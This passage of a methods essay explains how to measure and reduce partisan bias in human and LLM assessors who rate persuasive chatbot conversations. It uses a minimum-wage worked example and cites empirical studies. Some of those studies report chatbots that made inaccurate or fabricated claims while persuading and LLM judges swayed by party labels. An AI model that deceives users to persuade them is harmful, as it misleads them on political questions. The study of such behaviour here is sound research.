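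Researchers could also ask assessors how confident they are in each factual claim, then calculate how large a gap those beliefs would justify. In the example, that gap is 0.29. If the two assessors' estimates of the chatbot's honesty actually differed by 0.6, their beliefs about the figure would explain about half of the difference. The rest would need another explanation, such as partisan bias or different starting opinions of the chatbot. The result would be a rough guide at best, because it depends heavily on the assumed 90 and 50 per cent.

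Even when neither assessor is biased, a gap between them is a problem for anyone who uses the verdicts. Suppose a developer accepts a transcript as honest if the assessors' average estimate is above 0.5. With nine assessors like the first and one like the second, the average would be 0.52 and the transcript would pass. With one like the first and nine like the second, the average would be 0.29 and it would fail. The verdict depends on whom the developer recruited, even though nobody on either panel has reasoned badly. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to state figures that its assessors already believe. Those figures might be true, but agreement among like-minded assessors does not show that they are. MacCoun also notes that when two assessors disagree, both may be wrong.

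## Measuring the bias by swapping the direction of persuasion

To measure how far assessors favour their own side, a researcher has to show people on both sides of an issue two chatbots that behave in the same way but argue opposite positions. One transcript isn't enough. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage give a chatbot that argues for one an average of 5.4 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, and opponents give it 4.2. The supporters may be favouring their own side, or they may be generous people who would give almost any chatbot 5.4.

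This is the *swapped-direction design*. For AI transcripts, it has six steps:

1. Choose a question on which many people hold each view. Avoid questions with a settled factual answer, because a chatbot can hardly argue for the false answer without misinforming the user.
2. Record the assessors' views before they read anything, ideally days earlier and among unrelated questions. Chatbots write to persuade, so assessors who state a view only afterwards may have picked it up from the transcript.
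3. Generate conversations in both directions, using the same model and the same instructions except for the side to argue, much as developers do in paired-prompt tests of political even-handedness.
4. Match each transcript with one in the opposite direction that resembles it in conduct.
5. Assign the transcripts at random within each camp, so that supporters and opponents both read every transcript.
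6. Compare the ratings.

### A worked example

These are invented results for the two minimum-wage chatbots.

| Average fairness rating | Chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage | Chatbot argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Opponents | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Supporters rate the chatbot on their own side 1.4 points higher than the other one, and opponents rate theirs 0.6 points higher. The agreement effect is the average of these two gaps:

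agreement effect = [(5.4 − 4.0) + (4.8 − 4.2)] / 2 = 1.0

The direction effect compares the two columns:

direction effect = (5.4 + 4.2) / 2 − (4.0 + 4.8) / 2 = 4.8 − 4.4 = 0.4

Both formulas give the camps equal weight, because on an uneven panel part of the agreement effect would otherwise look like a direction effect.

The ratings don't show that the supporters are more than twice as biased as the opponents, because two different explanations would produce the same ratings. The supporters' gap is the agreement effect plus the direction effect (1.0 + 0.4), and the opponents' gap is the agreement effect minus the direction effect (1.0 − 0.4). If the chatbot arguing for a higher minimum wage behaved better and deserved an extra 0.4 points, then each camp favoured its own side by 1.0. If the two chatbots behaved equally well, supporters favoured their side by 1.4 and opponents by 0.6.

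The direction effect therefore has at least two explanations. The chatbot arguing against a higher minimum wage may have been less fair, perhaps because it left out more. Or both camps may share a slant. Even opponents of a higher minimum wage might feel that arguing for low-paid workers is kinder, or suspect that employers' money is behind the other chatbot. Recruiting more assessors or balancing the panel would not show which explanation is right, because a slant shared by both sides would remain. The researcher needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a check of each chatbot's factual claims.

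The agreement effect is easier to interpret, but it too combines bias with any blameless differences that arise from the two camps' different beliefs about wages.

### The regression

A real study would use many transcripts and estimate both effects together:

*y*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁*A*ᵢⱼ + β₂*D*ⱼ + β₃*S*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the rating that assessor *i* gives transcript *j*, and β₀ is the overall average. The other terms are:

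- *A*ᵢⱼ is ½ if the transcript argues for the assessor's side and −½ if it argues against it, so β₁ is the agreement effect;
- *D*ⱼ is ½ if the transcript argues for a higher minimum wage and −½ if it argues against one, so β₂ is the direction effect;
- *S*ᵢ is ½ for supporters and −½ for opponents, so β₃ is how much more generous supporters are in general;
- *u*ᵢ is the assessor's own leniency compared with others in the same camp;
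- *v*ⱼ is how fair the transcript seems compared with others in the same direction;
- *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains.

For the invented ratings, β₀ is 4.6, β₁ is 1.0, β₂ is 0.4 and β₃ is 0.2. A supporter reading the transcript in favour of a higher minimum wage should on average give 4.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1, which is the 5.4 in the table.

The terms *u* and *v* are *random effects*, meaning that the regression treats the assessors and transcripts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Without *v*, the regression would count a thousand ratings of one pair of transcripts as a thousand independent tests of the direction effect, although they concern only two conversations.

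Suppose transcripts vary in how fair they seem, for reasons unrelated to direction, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With one transcript in each direction, this variation alone would give the difference between the two a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly three times the direction effect in the example. With 50 in each direction, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 0.16.

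The agreement effect is less prone to this problem. Both camps read every transcript, so anything that makes a transcript seem fairer to everyone cancels out. But a single pair might contain a phrase that irritates one camp, so the researcher still needs several pairs. Letting β₁ vary between them can show whether the effect holds across pairs.

### Identical methods and reversed results

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) used half of this design to study academic reviewers. Mahoney sent 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* a manuscript describing an invented experiment, and 67 returned a review. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it once the rewards stop. The journal strongly promoted behaviour modification, which relies on such rewards, so Mahoney assumed that its reviewers would want the experiment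 to find no such effect.

Every copy of the manuscript had the same introduction and methods. One group of reviewers saw results in favour of rewards. For another group, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves, so that the same graph supported the opposite conclusion. Reviewers who saw welcome results rated the methods 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who saw unwelcome results rated the identical methods 2.4. Their average recommendations were 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between accepting the paper with moderate revisions and either rejecting it or asking for major ones. But the two groups rated the relevance of the topic almost equally, at 5.2 and 4.9.

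Another group received no results and rated the methods 3.4, about midway between the other two. This is weak evidence that welcome results raised the rating and unwelcome ones lowered it, because each of these groups had only 12 to 14 reviewers.

The manuscript's accidental error was a claim that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read welcome results pointed out the inconsistency, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. Researchers could plant such an error on purpose, for example by having both minimum-wage chatbots make the same mistake in converting an hourly wage into weekly pay, and then count how many assessors in each camp report it. Unlike a fairness rating, this count doesn't depend on how people use a seven-point scale.

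Mahoney's reviewers all came from one camp, so he had only one row of the table. The gap of 1.8 points in their ratings of the methods combines an agreement effect and a direction effect, and his data can't separate the two. Perhaps any psychologist would have preferred the first version. A later trial by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues suggests that reviewers like positive findings. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary published by the science editors' association EASE, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a report that described either a positive finding or no difference. Those who read the no-difference version found more errors and gave its methods lower scores.

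That preference explains less of Mahoney's result than it might seem to, because his unwelcome version also reported an effect, only in the opposite direction. Other shared preferences could still explain the result. Mahoney could have tested for them by also recruiting psychologists who believed that rewards undermine interest. If the gap came from agreement, they should have preferred the version that the behaviourists disliked. He also inferred the reviewers' views from their connection with the journal, but asking them in advance would have been safer.

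The reviewers' ratings of the methods barely agreed. Their reliability was 0.03, although the reviewers had predicted 0.69. If assessors of persuasion are even half as inconsistent, a study will need many ratings of each transcript.

### Equal instructions and unequal conduct

Mahoney had made up his data, so he could reverse the results by relabelling a graph. But a chatbot that argues both sides of a real question produces two different conversations, and it may not be equally honest in both, even with identical instructions.

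In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK participants on a politically balanced set of 707 issues. They used another model to check 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The same instruction cut GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 in another, but had a smaller effect on an older version of GPT-4o.

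These comparisons cover different models and instructions rather than different political sides, but they show that the wording of an instruction is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Researchers also can't match transcripts for honesty by choosing ones that changed users' minds equally. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

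*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots arguing for opposing sides. The chatbots argued for one of two candidates in three national elections, or for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In each election, the two chatbots used the same template with the candidates' names swapped. The template for the standard version included instructions to be respectful and fact-based. An AI fact-checker then scored the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100.

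| Contest | Less accurate chatbot | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | pro-Trump | 22.5 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | pro-Nawrocki | about 6 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | pro-Poilievre | about 2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, psychedelics | neither | about 1, within chance |

In all three elections, the chatbot promoting the candidate further to the right was less accurate. In Canada, the accuracy gap grew from about 2 points to about 7 when the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts. In Poland, it grew from about 6 points to about 12 when they told the chatbots not to tailor their messages to the listener.

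The American gap also shrank during the conversation, from about 35 points in the chatbots' first message to under 10 by the fourth on a straight-line estimate, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate. Lin and colleagues later had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and statements for Trump were again less accurate, by an average of 49 points.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". A slanted fact-checker could produce the same pattern, so Lin and colleagues checked theirs in two ways. On a separate set of 207 news links, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62. A crowd of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also reviewed its verdicts on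 80 statements from the American conversations, and on average agreed with all 80. This second check is weaker evidence because people saw each verdict before judging it and may have deferred to it. Still, a slanted fact-checker is unlikely to explain the whole 22.5-point gap.

The harm such a mismatch does to a study of assessors depends on who notices it. Suppose the chatbot arguing against a higher minimum wage makes a false claim that lowers its rating by one point among those who spot it. If both supporters and opponents spot it, the direction effect rises from 0.4 to 1.4 and the agreement effect stays at 1.0. If only supporters spot it, their rating of that chatbot falls from 4.0 to 3.0 and the opponents' rating stays at 4.8. The agreement effect is then 1.5 and the direction effect 0.9. The behavior of Mahoney's reviewers suggests that the second case is common. Part of the 0.5 increase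 in the agreement effect may be bias, since opponents could have looked harder, but part may come from supporters happening to know the true figure.

Pairs can also differ in how far the conversation shifts opinion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on two questions, including whether to raise the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both questions, GPT-5 shifted opinion by 21 percentage points when it argued for the liberal position and 12 when it argued for the conservative one. The other three models were about twice as persuasive in the liberal direction.

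Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models argue better for liberal policies or whether conservative participants were easier to persuade, because the two directions had different audiences. Transcripts from a study like this would be poorly matched, because the user would start out as a sceptic in one direction and a supporter in the other, and would give way more often in one of them. An assessor's opinion of the user's new belief could then affect the rating. To prevent this, a researcher could write a script for an undecided user who raises equivalent doubts in both conversations, and cut both transcripts before the user states a conclusion, although this would make the conversations less realistic.

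### Ways to match the transcripts

Fact-checking both transcripts deals with the largest mismatch that researchers have measured. The researcher can discard pairs whose accuracy scores differ too much, or add accuracy to the regression so that β₂ measures the difference between equally accurate transcripts. Neither approach detects a slanted selection of facts. In one example printed by Lin and colleagues, a pro-Trump chatbot attacks Kamala Harris's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains. The fact-checker gave it 95 out of 100 but noted that it presented a biased view of the proposal. A chatbot arguing about the minimum wage could score 100 without ever mentioning small businesses.

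Discarding inaccurate transcripts also makes sense only for some purposes. A developer testing whether a model persuades fairly in both directions should keep them, because inaccuracy is part of the model's conduct. A researcher measuring the *assessors* can leave them out, because the aim is to see how people judge conduct that is equally good or bad.

Matching transcripts on tactics comes closer to what a legitimacy judgment is about. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasive strategies, including appeals to morals and values, named sources and numbers, and the admission of uncertainty or trade-offs. A researcher could pair transcripts with similar scores on all ten. When a human research assistant checked 100 of the conversations, the human and model ratings were positively correlated for every strategy, but they agreed less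 well on presenting the conversation as joint problem-solving and on admitting uncertainty or trade-offs. The weaker agreement on the latter is a problem because whether a chatbot admits its policy's drawbacks matters a great deal to whether it was fair. Similar scores can also hide differences in content. Accusing someone of letting their neighbours work for poverty pay and accusing them of putting those neighbours out of work are both moral appeals, but assessors may think only one of the accusations is deserved.

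Researchers can match two transcripts most closely by editing one to make the other. They change only the words needed to reverse the direction of persuasion, which produces a *minimal pair*. The greeting, the length, the number of claims and most of the remark about decent people stay the same. Deans-Browne and colleagues came close to this with their inconsistent arguments, which reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same sentences.

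Editing a transcript to reverse its direction can make its factual claims false. If one chatbot tells the user that restaurant employment in a neighbouring region grew by 2 per cent, and the edited version replaces "grew" with "fell", at least one of them is wrong. The researcher could set both conversations in an invented region, as Mahoney invented the children in his study, or find two true figures from different places. Assessors will still find one figure more plausible than the other, so neither approach removes the influence of their prior beliefs. An edited transcript may also read less naturally than the original. It is therefore better to start half of the pairs from a transcript in favour of a higher minimum wage and half from one against, so that any clumsiness affects both directions equally.

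Minimal pairs seem the best choice for estimating the agreement effect, because they give the two camps the fewest real differences to react to. Their weakness is that the conversations never took place. A careful study would therefore add some unedited pairs, matched on accuracy and tactics. If the agreement effect is about the same size in both sets, poor matching is unlikely to explain it. If it is much larger in the unedited pairs, the camps are most likely responding to differences that the matching missed.

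### Showing each assessor one direction or both

The estimate is more precise when each assessor reads both minimum-wage transcripts, because the assessor's general leniency affects both ratings and cancels out when they are compared. If differences in leniency accounted for half the variance in ratings of each transcript, 50 people who each read both would measure one camp's gap as precisely as 200 people who each read one.

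The drawback is that people who see both versions can work out what the study is about. An assessor who has just given one chatbot a 5 for fairness, and then sees the same remark about decent people from a chatbot arguing the other side, may give another 5 to avoid looking partisan. This would shrink the agreement effect in the study without changing how the same person judges a single transcript at work, where there is usually no matching one to compare it with. Seeing both sides doesn't always remove the effect. In the capital punishment experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, every student read a study from each side, and supporters and opponents both still favoured the study that agreed with them. But those two studies used different methods, which gave the students a respectable reason to rate them differently. With minimal pairs, the inconsistency would be much more obvious.

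A compromise is to give every assessor transcripts in both directions but never both members of a pair, so that nobody reads the same words twice. Someone might read a case for a higher minimum wage, a case against gun control and eight more transcripts on other questions, half of which agree with their recorded views. The regression can then separate an assessor's general leniency from the effect of agreeing with a transcript. Tannenbaum and colleagues did something similar when they attached liberal and conservative examples to different nudges, and they still found a partisan gap.

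If the budget allows only a small panel that reads both members of each pair, the researcher should at least randomise which comes first and analyse the first ratings separately, because assessors give those before they have an earlier rating to be consistent with. If the agreement effect is large in the first ratings and smaller in the second, that would suggest that comparing the two sides reduces the bias, which Tannenbaum and colleagues proposed but did not test.

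## Hiding the stance from assessors or asking them to set their own aside

A swapped-direction study measures the agreement effect but doesn't reduce it. Someone who needs a usable verdict on a transcript can try *blinding*, which means hiding the persuader's identity or the side the persuasion serves from assessors. They can also let assessors see the side and tell them to disregard it. Blinding seems safer where it is possible, but a conversation about the minimum wage is hard to blind.

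### Details that a researcher can remove

Some of the information that sways assessors comes from outside the conversation. A researcher can leave out the name of the trade union or employers' association that runs the chatbot, the party it supports, and the chatbot's instructions on which side to argue. The researcher can also end the transcript before the user announces a new opinion.

Most of these cuts do little harm, but two remove useful evidence. An instruction to invent a deadline would show that the chatbot's false urgency was deliberate, so the researcher should keep that line and delete only the words that name the side. The end of the conversation may include the user's own account of what changed their mind, one of the few clues to whether it was the reasons or the pressure. Assessors should still know that the persuader was a machine, because they might otherwise suspect bots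 mainly on the opposing side.

The argument itself remains, and a chatbot can't make a case for a higher minimum wage without revealing that it wants one.

### What party names did to the coding of political texts

Deleting names can matter because a name alone can change how people read a sentence. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They attributed each statement at random to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the radical-right Freedom Party or no party. One coder might see a promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy" attributed to the Greens, while another saw it attributed to the Freedom Party. The coders then decided whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration,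 or neutral or unclear.

Attributing a statement to the Greens multiplied the odds of a more positive code by about 2.6, compared with the same statement without a party name. Attributing it to the Freedom Party roughly halved the odds. Naming either of the two centrist parties made no difference. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results also suggest that coders relied on the party name when a statement was ambiguous.

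The experiment concerns what coders believed about the parties, not which party they supported, so it doesn't measure partisan bias. A coder who reads a vague Freedom Party sentence as hostile to immigration may well be right about what the party meant. But the coders' task was to classify the statement, and the party's name affected their answers. If assessors of the minimum-wage transcript knew that a trade union ran the chatbot, they would probably use their beliefs about unions to interpret unclear passages, and supporters and opponents of unions would interpret them differently.

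Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements to four language models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Across the four models, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. The centrist parties' names also affected the models' labels, though they had not affected the human coders'. The names still had an effect when the researchers told the models not to consider the party. On a second set of statements, most of them about less divisive subjects, the models' labels did not differ systematically by party.

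Anyone using an LLM judge should therefore delete the persuader's affiliation instead of asking the model to ignore it. Newer models may be better at ignoring it. Testing this is easy because a model, unlike a human assessor, can read the same transcript under each affiliation without remembering the earlier reading.

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested whether hiding the party helps, with samples of 2,000 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants read sentences attributed either to a real party or to "X". Some sentences took a clear position, for instance that immigration should be made more difficult. Others only touched on the subject, for instance by saying that many immigrants were crossing the border. Participants had to say whether the party was for or against something or had taken no position.

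Hiding the party's name did not reduce the influence of participants' ideology in either country, but that influence was already small. Almost everyone understood the clear sentences, and people ideologically distant from a party were about as accurate as those close to it. Ideology slightly affected how people read the vague sentences, and the pattern differed between the two countries. In an exploratory analysis, 85 per cent of participants read a position into a vague sentence when it named the party, compared with 80 per cent when it named only "X". On immigration, however, hiding the name made such readings more common.

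These participants were identifying a party's position, which is much less contentious than judging whether a chatbot treated someone fairly. The experiment therefore can't show how well blinding would work where assessors' politics matter more.

Removing a name can also leave related clues in place. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 20 annotators' ratings of Polish political posts. The model gave the names of politicians from the ruling coalition lower scores for emotional positivity than those of opposition politicians. Party and gender together explained 66.5 per cent of the variation in these scores. After the researchers removed 459 posts that mentioned the politicians and retrained the model, the figure fell to 42.1 per cent. Some posts about relatives or associates remained, including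 posts about one leading politician's twin brother.

It is unclear whether the annotators' own politics caused the bias. Those who answered a later questionnaire were socially progressive, yet the model also scored politicians from a far-right opposition party above those from the government. If the annotators were the source, the bias arose even though the researchers had asked them to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it.

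### Ways to disguise the side

Researchers can also try to hide which side the chatbot is arguing for. The table shows four methods applied to the minimum-wage chatbot's remark about shame.

| Method | What the assessor reads |
|---|---|
| Redact the topic words | "Most decent people would be ashamed to let their neighbours (words removed)." |
| Move the tactic to a neutral topic | "Most decent people would be ashamed to make their neighbours wait for a later bus." |
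| Show single turns | The original remark, without the rest of the conversation |
| Have other people extract the tactics | "The persuader implied that decent people would be ashamed to disagree." |

Redaction suits this remark because the pressure is still visible when the topic is removed. It doesn't work for the claim that low-paid workers spend almost all their income locally. The words that reveal the side, "low-paid", "income" and "locally", are also the substance of the claim, so removing them leaves nothing to judge. Redaction can also hide deception. An assessor who reads only that something "grew by 2 per cent" cannot discover that the chatbot made the figure up. Someone who can see the full transcript, and therefore the stance, would have to check each claim and mark the false ones.

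A neutral topic might work better, since the partisan gap disappeared when Tannenbaum and colleagues described nudges without a political example. But changing the topic can change the tactic. Assessors might find it absurdly disproportionate to shame someone over a bus timetable, whereas some guilt about poverty pay may be reasonable. The timetable also has no obvious equivalent of the small businesses that the chatbot left out. This method is useful for finding out which tactics people accept in general, but less useful for assessing a particular conversation.

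Showing assessors a single turn hides the chatbot's side only when the turn is vague, such as "I understand your doubts, but you don't have long to decide." The remark in the table gives the side away. Assessors also lose the context that shows whether a turn is misleading. They can't tell that the urgency is false unless they have read the earlier message in which the chatbot said the petition would stay open until June. They can't tell whether the chatbot left out small businesses, because it might have mentioned them in another turn. They also can't see repetition, and an appeal that is harmless once can become badgering by the fifth time.

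Extraction seems the most promising method for judging manipulative pressure. One group reads the whole transcript and describes the chatbot's conduct in neutral words. Another group, which never learns the topic, judges how serious that conduct is. But the first group knows which side the chatbot argued for and decides what to report. A supporter of a higher minimum wage might describe the remark about shame as "an appeal to conscience", or leave it out. A researcher could limit this bias by giving the first group a fixed list of questions and having people from both sides of the issue describe every transcript.

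Even a good description may not be enough for assessors to judge whether a claim or omission was misleading. "The persuader left out an objection" could refer to a trivial objection or to the strongest argument against the policy, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which. It therefore makes sense for the blinded group to judge shame, urgency and similar pressure, and for people who know the topic to check facts and omissions.

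### Testing whether assessors can guess the side

A disguise has *leaked* if assessors can still tell which side the chatbot was on. Researchers can test for this by asking assessors to guess the side, preferably after they have finished rating, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for clues.

Some people will guess from their own reaction. If they disliked a transcript, they may assume that it came from the other side. A suitable measure has to allow for such habits:

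leakage = share guessing "for" when the chatbot argued for − share guessing "for" when it argued against

For example, assessors might make 100 guesses about disguised transcripts in favour of a higher minimum wage and 100 about transcripts against one. If they guess "for" 60 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, leakage is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. If every guess were correct, leakage would be 1. If assessors couldn't tell the two sides apart, it would be about 0, even if they always guessed "against". With 200 independent guesses, chance alone would rarely produce leakage above 0.14.

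Guesses about the same transcript are not really independent, since one revealing word can tip off every reader. The researcher should therefore also calculate leakage for each transcript, and rewrite or discard those that give the side away. Assessors' stated confidence is also worth recording, because someone who is sure the chatbot was an opponent may mark it down even if the guess is wrong. Such mistakes make the ratings less accurate, but they don't consistently favour one side if they are equally common in both directions.

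A leakage score of zero doesn't prove that the blinded ratings are any good, because removing all the text would also produce it. To check, a researcher could include some conversations with obvious manipulation. If blinded assessors rate those as highly as honest conversations, the blinding has removed the evidence they needed to tell the two apart.

The best way to measure how much blinding reduces the agreement effect is to randomly assign assessors to read either the disguised transcripts or the originals. Comparing blinded assessors who guessed the stance correctly with those who did not would be a mistake. People who care a lot about the minimum wage are probably better at recognising the arguments, and caring might also make them more biased.

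### Asking for fairness or imagining the opposite

When researchers can't hide the stance, they can ask assessors to be fair, but this has a poor record. Edwards and Smith told their students to judge only whether a conclusion followed from its premise, and Tannenbaum and colleagues told people to set the political example aside. Both groups still favoured their own side.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared asking people to set their views aside with a more specific instruction. It repeated the capital punishment experiment in which supporters and opponents had each preferred the study that agreed with them. According to the wording in *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), some participants were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they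 would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

Stafford reports that participants who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment, while those who imagined the opposite result no longer rated the study that agreed with their views higher, and their opinions did not become more extreme. Lord and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the request for fairness did. They found the same in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. According to a catalogue summary of their paper, the two experiments had 150 participants in total, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

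A wish to please the experimenters doesn't explain the result well, because the request for fairness made the desired behaviour much more obvious and yet had less effect. Stafford concludes that people wanted to reach the truth but lacked a method. A request for fairness may also change little because most people think they are already being fair.

The equivalent question for someone assessing a transcript would be, "Would I have given this rating if a chatbot on the other side had done the same thing?" This works well for the remark about shame, because the assessor can easily imagine the reversed chatbot shaming someone for putting their neighbours out of work. It helps less with facts, because an assessor who believes that restaurant employment fell might honestly answer that they would have accepted the opposite figure, which they think is true.

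Lord and colleagues also found that people became less biased when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable, even without explicit instruction. This somewhat supports showing assessors the two minimum-wage transcripts side by side, though the findings come from ratings of research and impressions of personality. The evidence also doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a long day of rating.

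### Warning people about partisan bias

A warning might work where a request for fairness doesn't, because it tells people what to guard against. *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (Ferrari, 2026) tested a warning in an online experiment with 798 Americans and excluded independents from the analysis. Participants said whether they supported eight policies, including a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage. For some policies, they first read that members of Congress from one party supported the proposal and those from the other opposed it.

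Ferrari asked all participants to think carefully. A randomly chosen group also read that their own party in Congress, like the other party, sometimes supports policies that many of its voters would reject if they thought carefully about them. The table shows how much the party information changed support, in percentage points.

| Participants | Party said to support the policy | Without the warning | With the warning |
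|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Republicans | +30.4 | +16.6 |
| Democrats | Republicans | −20.2 | −14.2 |
| Republicans | Democrats | −26.0 | −30.0 |
| Democrats | Democrats | +5.2 | +5.7 |

The warning clearly reduced the party's influence in only one case, where Republicans followed their own party less, by 13.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 24.9). The 6-point reduction among Democrats could be due to chance (*p* = 0.085), and the changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats already supported most of the policies, so their own party's endorsement had little room to matter. That can't explain why Republicans reacted just as strongly against policies that Democrats supported.

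People in both parties who read the message were less confident that they could tell what a policy contained from who endorsed it. They apparently accepted that party endorsements were unreliable but still followed them to some extent.

Ferrari measured support for policies, not judgments of legitimacy, which might respond differently. Following a trusted party on an obscure budget question can be sensible. A warning to assessors would also have to address a different mistake, forgiving a chatbot's conduct because of the side it serves.

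Uneven effects like these could make assessors' combined ratings more slanted even while reducing their average bias. If supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage each rate chatbots on their own side 1 point higher, the two biases cancel out when a researcher averages the camps. If a warning then halves the bias among opponents but doesn't change it among supporters, the combined ratings will favour the chatbot arguing for a higher minimum wage by 0.25 points.

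### The definition that assessors receive

Assessors may also disagree because they are looking for different things. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested how much this matters with 354 Americans. Each participant read six news articles from a set of 300 and rated them from 1 to 6 for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. The researchers randomly varied the definitions, so that linguistic bias meant loaded words for some participants and grammar that shifts responsibility, or demeaning labels, for others.

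Average ratings of linguistic bias were 3.77 with the first definition, 3.40 with the second and 2.97 with the third. The definition mattered less for the other types. Ratings differed by at most 0.34 points for gender bias and about 0.2 points for political and context bias. Lengthening a definition without changing its meaning had little effect. Participants' political orientation changed the ratings by less than 0.10 points.

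Wessel and colleagues' figure for politics describes only whether conservatives saw more bias than liberals *overall*, so this result doesn't show that definitions matter more than partisan bias. In the regression for a swapped-direction study, that overall difference corresponds to β₃, a camp's general generosity, rather than β₁, the agreement effect. If liberals saw more bias in conservative articles and conservatives saw more in liberal ones, the two tendencies could cancel out and leave β₃ near zero. The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students who watched the Beirut coverage disagreed in this way.

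The result still matters for legitimacy judgments, because some definitions of manipulation cover the remark about shame and others don't. Giving all assessors the same definition would remove this source of disagreement, but they could still apply the definition more leniently to their own side.

A shared definition doesn't guarantee consistent ratings either. Wessel and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between people using the same definition. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.56 for political bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. More confident participants gave more extreme ratings, but their confidence did not predict whether others agreed with them. Researchers should therefore be wary of giving extra weight to confident assessors' ratings.

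The choice of definition matters even more with LLM judges. Wessel and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that changing the definition shifted their ratings more than human ratings in nearly every comparison. For linguistic bias, the largest difference was 1.47 points for GPT-4o, compared with about 0.8 for people.

### Narrow questions about conduct

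A broad question such as "How fair was this conversation?" leaves assessors to decide what counts as unfair, what to look for and how serious each fault is. Their politics could affect all three decisions. Researchers can take some of those decisions away from assessors by giving them a list of narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot mentioned the policy's main drawback or implied that only bad people disagree. Requiring assessors to copy out the sentence that shows each fault makes the list stricter. To assess urgency, researchers could ask whether the chatbot gave a deadline and whether anything else in the conversation contradicts it.

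Indirect evidence suggests that this would help. When Reins and Wiegmann asked people whether a deceptive politician had lied, party made little difference to their answers. In the experiment by van der Velden and colleagues, people of every ideology could identify a clearly stated position, but other knowledge and beliefs could influence how they interpreted vague sentences.

But even a narrow question can invite bias. The two camps who watched the Beirut coverage disagreed even about what percentage of the references to Israel were favourable. They relied on memory and had to decide for themselves what "favourable" meant. A good question can be answered from the transcript, and having to copy out the sentence makes it harder to report a nonexistent fault or overlook a real one. Everyone should also answer every question about every transcript, so that both sides get an equally thorough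 check.

Assessors may still play down their own side's faults when they turn the answers into a verdict. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for example by always giving a false deadline twice the weight of a remark about shame. The weights are a moral judgment, but they apply equally to both sides. A fixed list of questions will miss any trick its author did not think of, so assessors need a space to report other problems, and partisan bias can return there.

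None of the studies described here asked both narrow and global questions about the same persuasive conversation. A researcher could randomly give half the assessors in each camp the list of narrow questions and the other half the global question, using the same transcripts of persuasion in both directions. The agreement effect would have to be expressed in standard deviations because the two scales differ. If the effect were smaller with the list, the researcher would also need to check that the list still separated honest conversations from manipulative ones, because questions that everyone answers identically can show no bias and still be useless.

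## Panels balanced between opposing views

When assessors can see which side a chatbot is on and can't fully disregard it, a researcher can still try to make their biases cancel out. A *balanced panel* has equal numbers, or equal weight, from each side of the question. In the invented ratings of the two minimum-wage chatbots, supporters of an increase gave 5.4 to the chatbot arguing for it and 4.0 to the one arguing against it, while opponents gave them 4.2 and 4.8. If a share *p* of the panel supports the increase, the panel's averages are

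- for the chatbot arguing for an increase: 5.4*p* + 4.2(1 − *p*)
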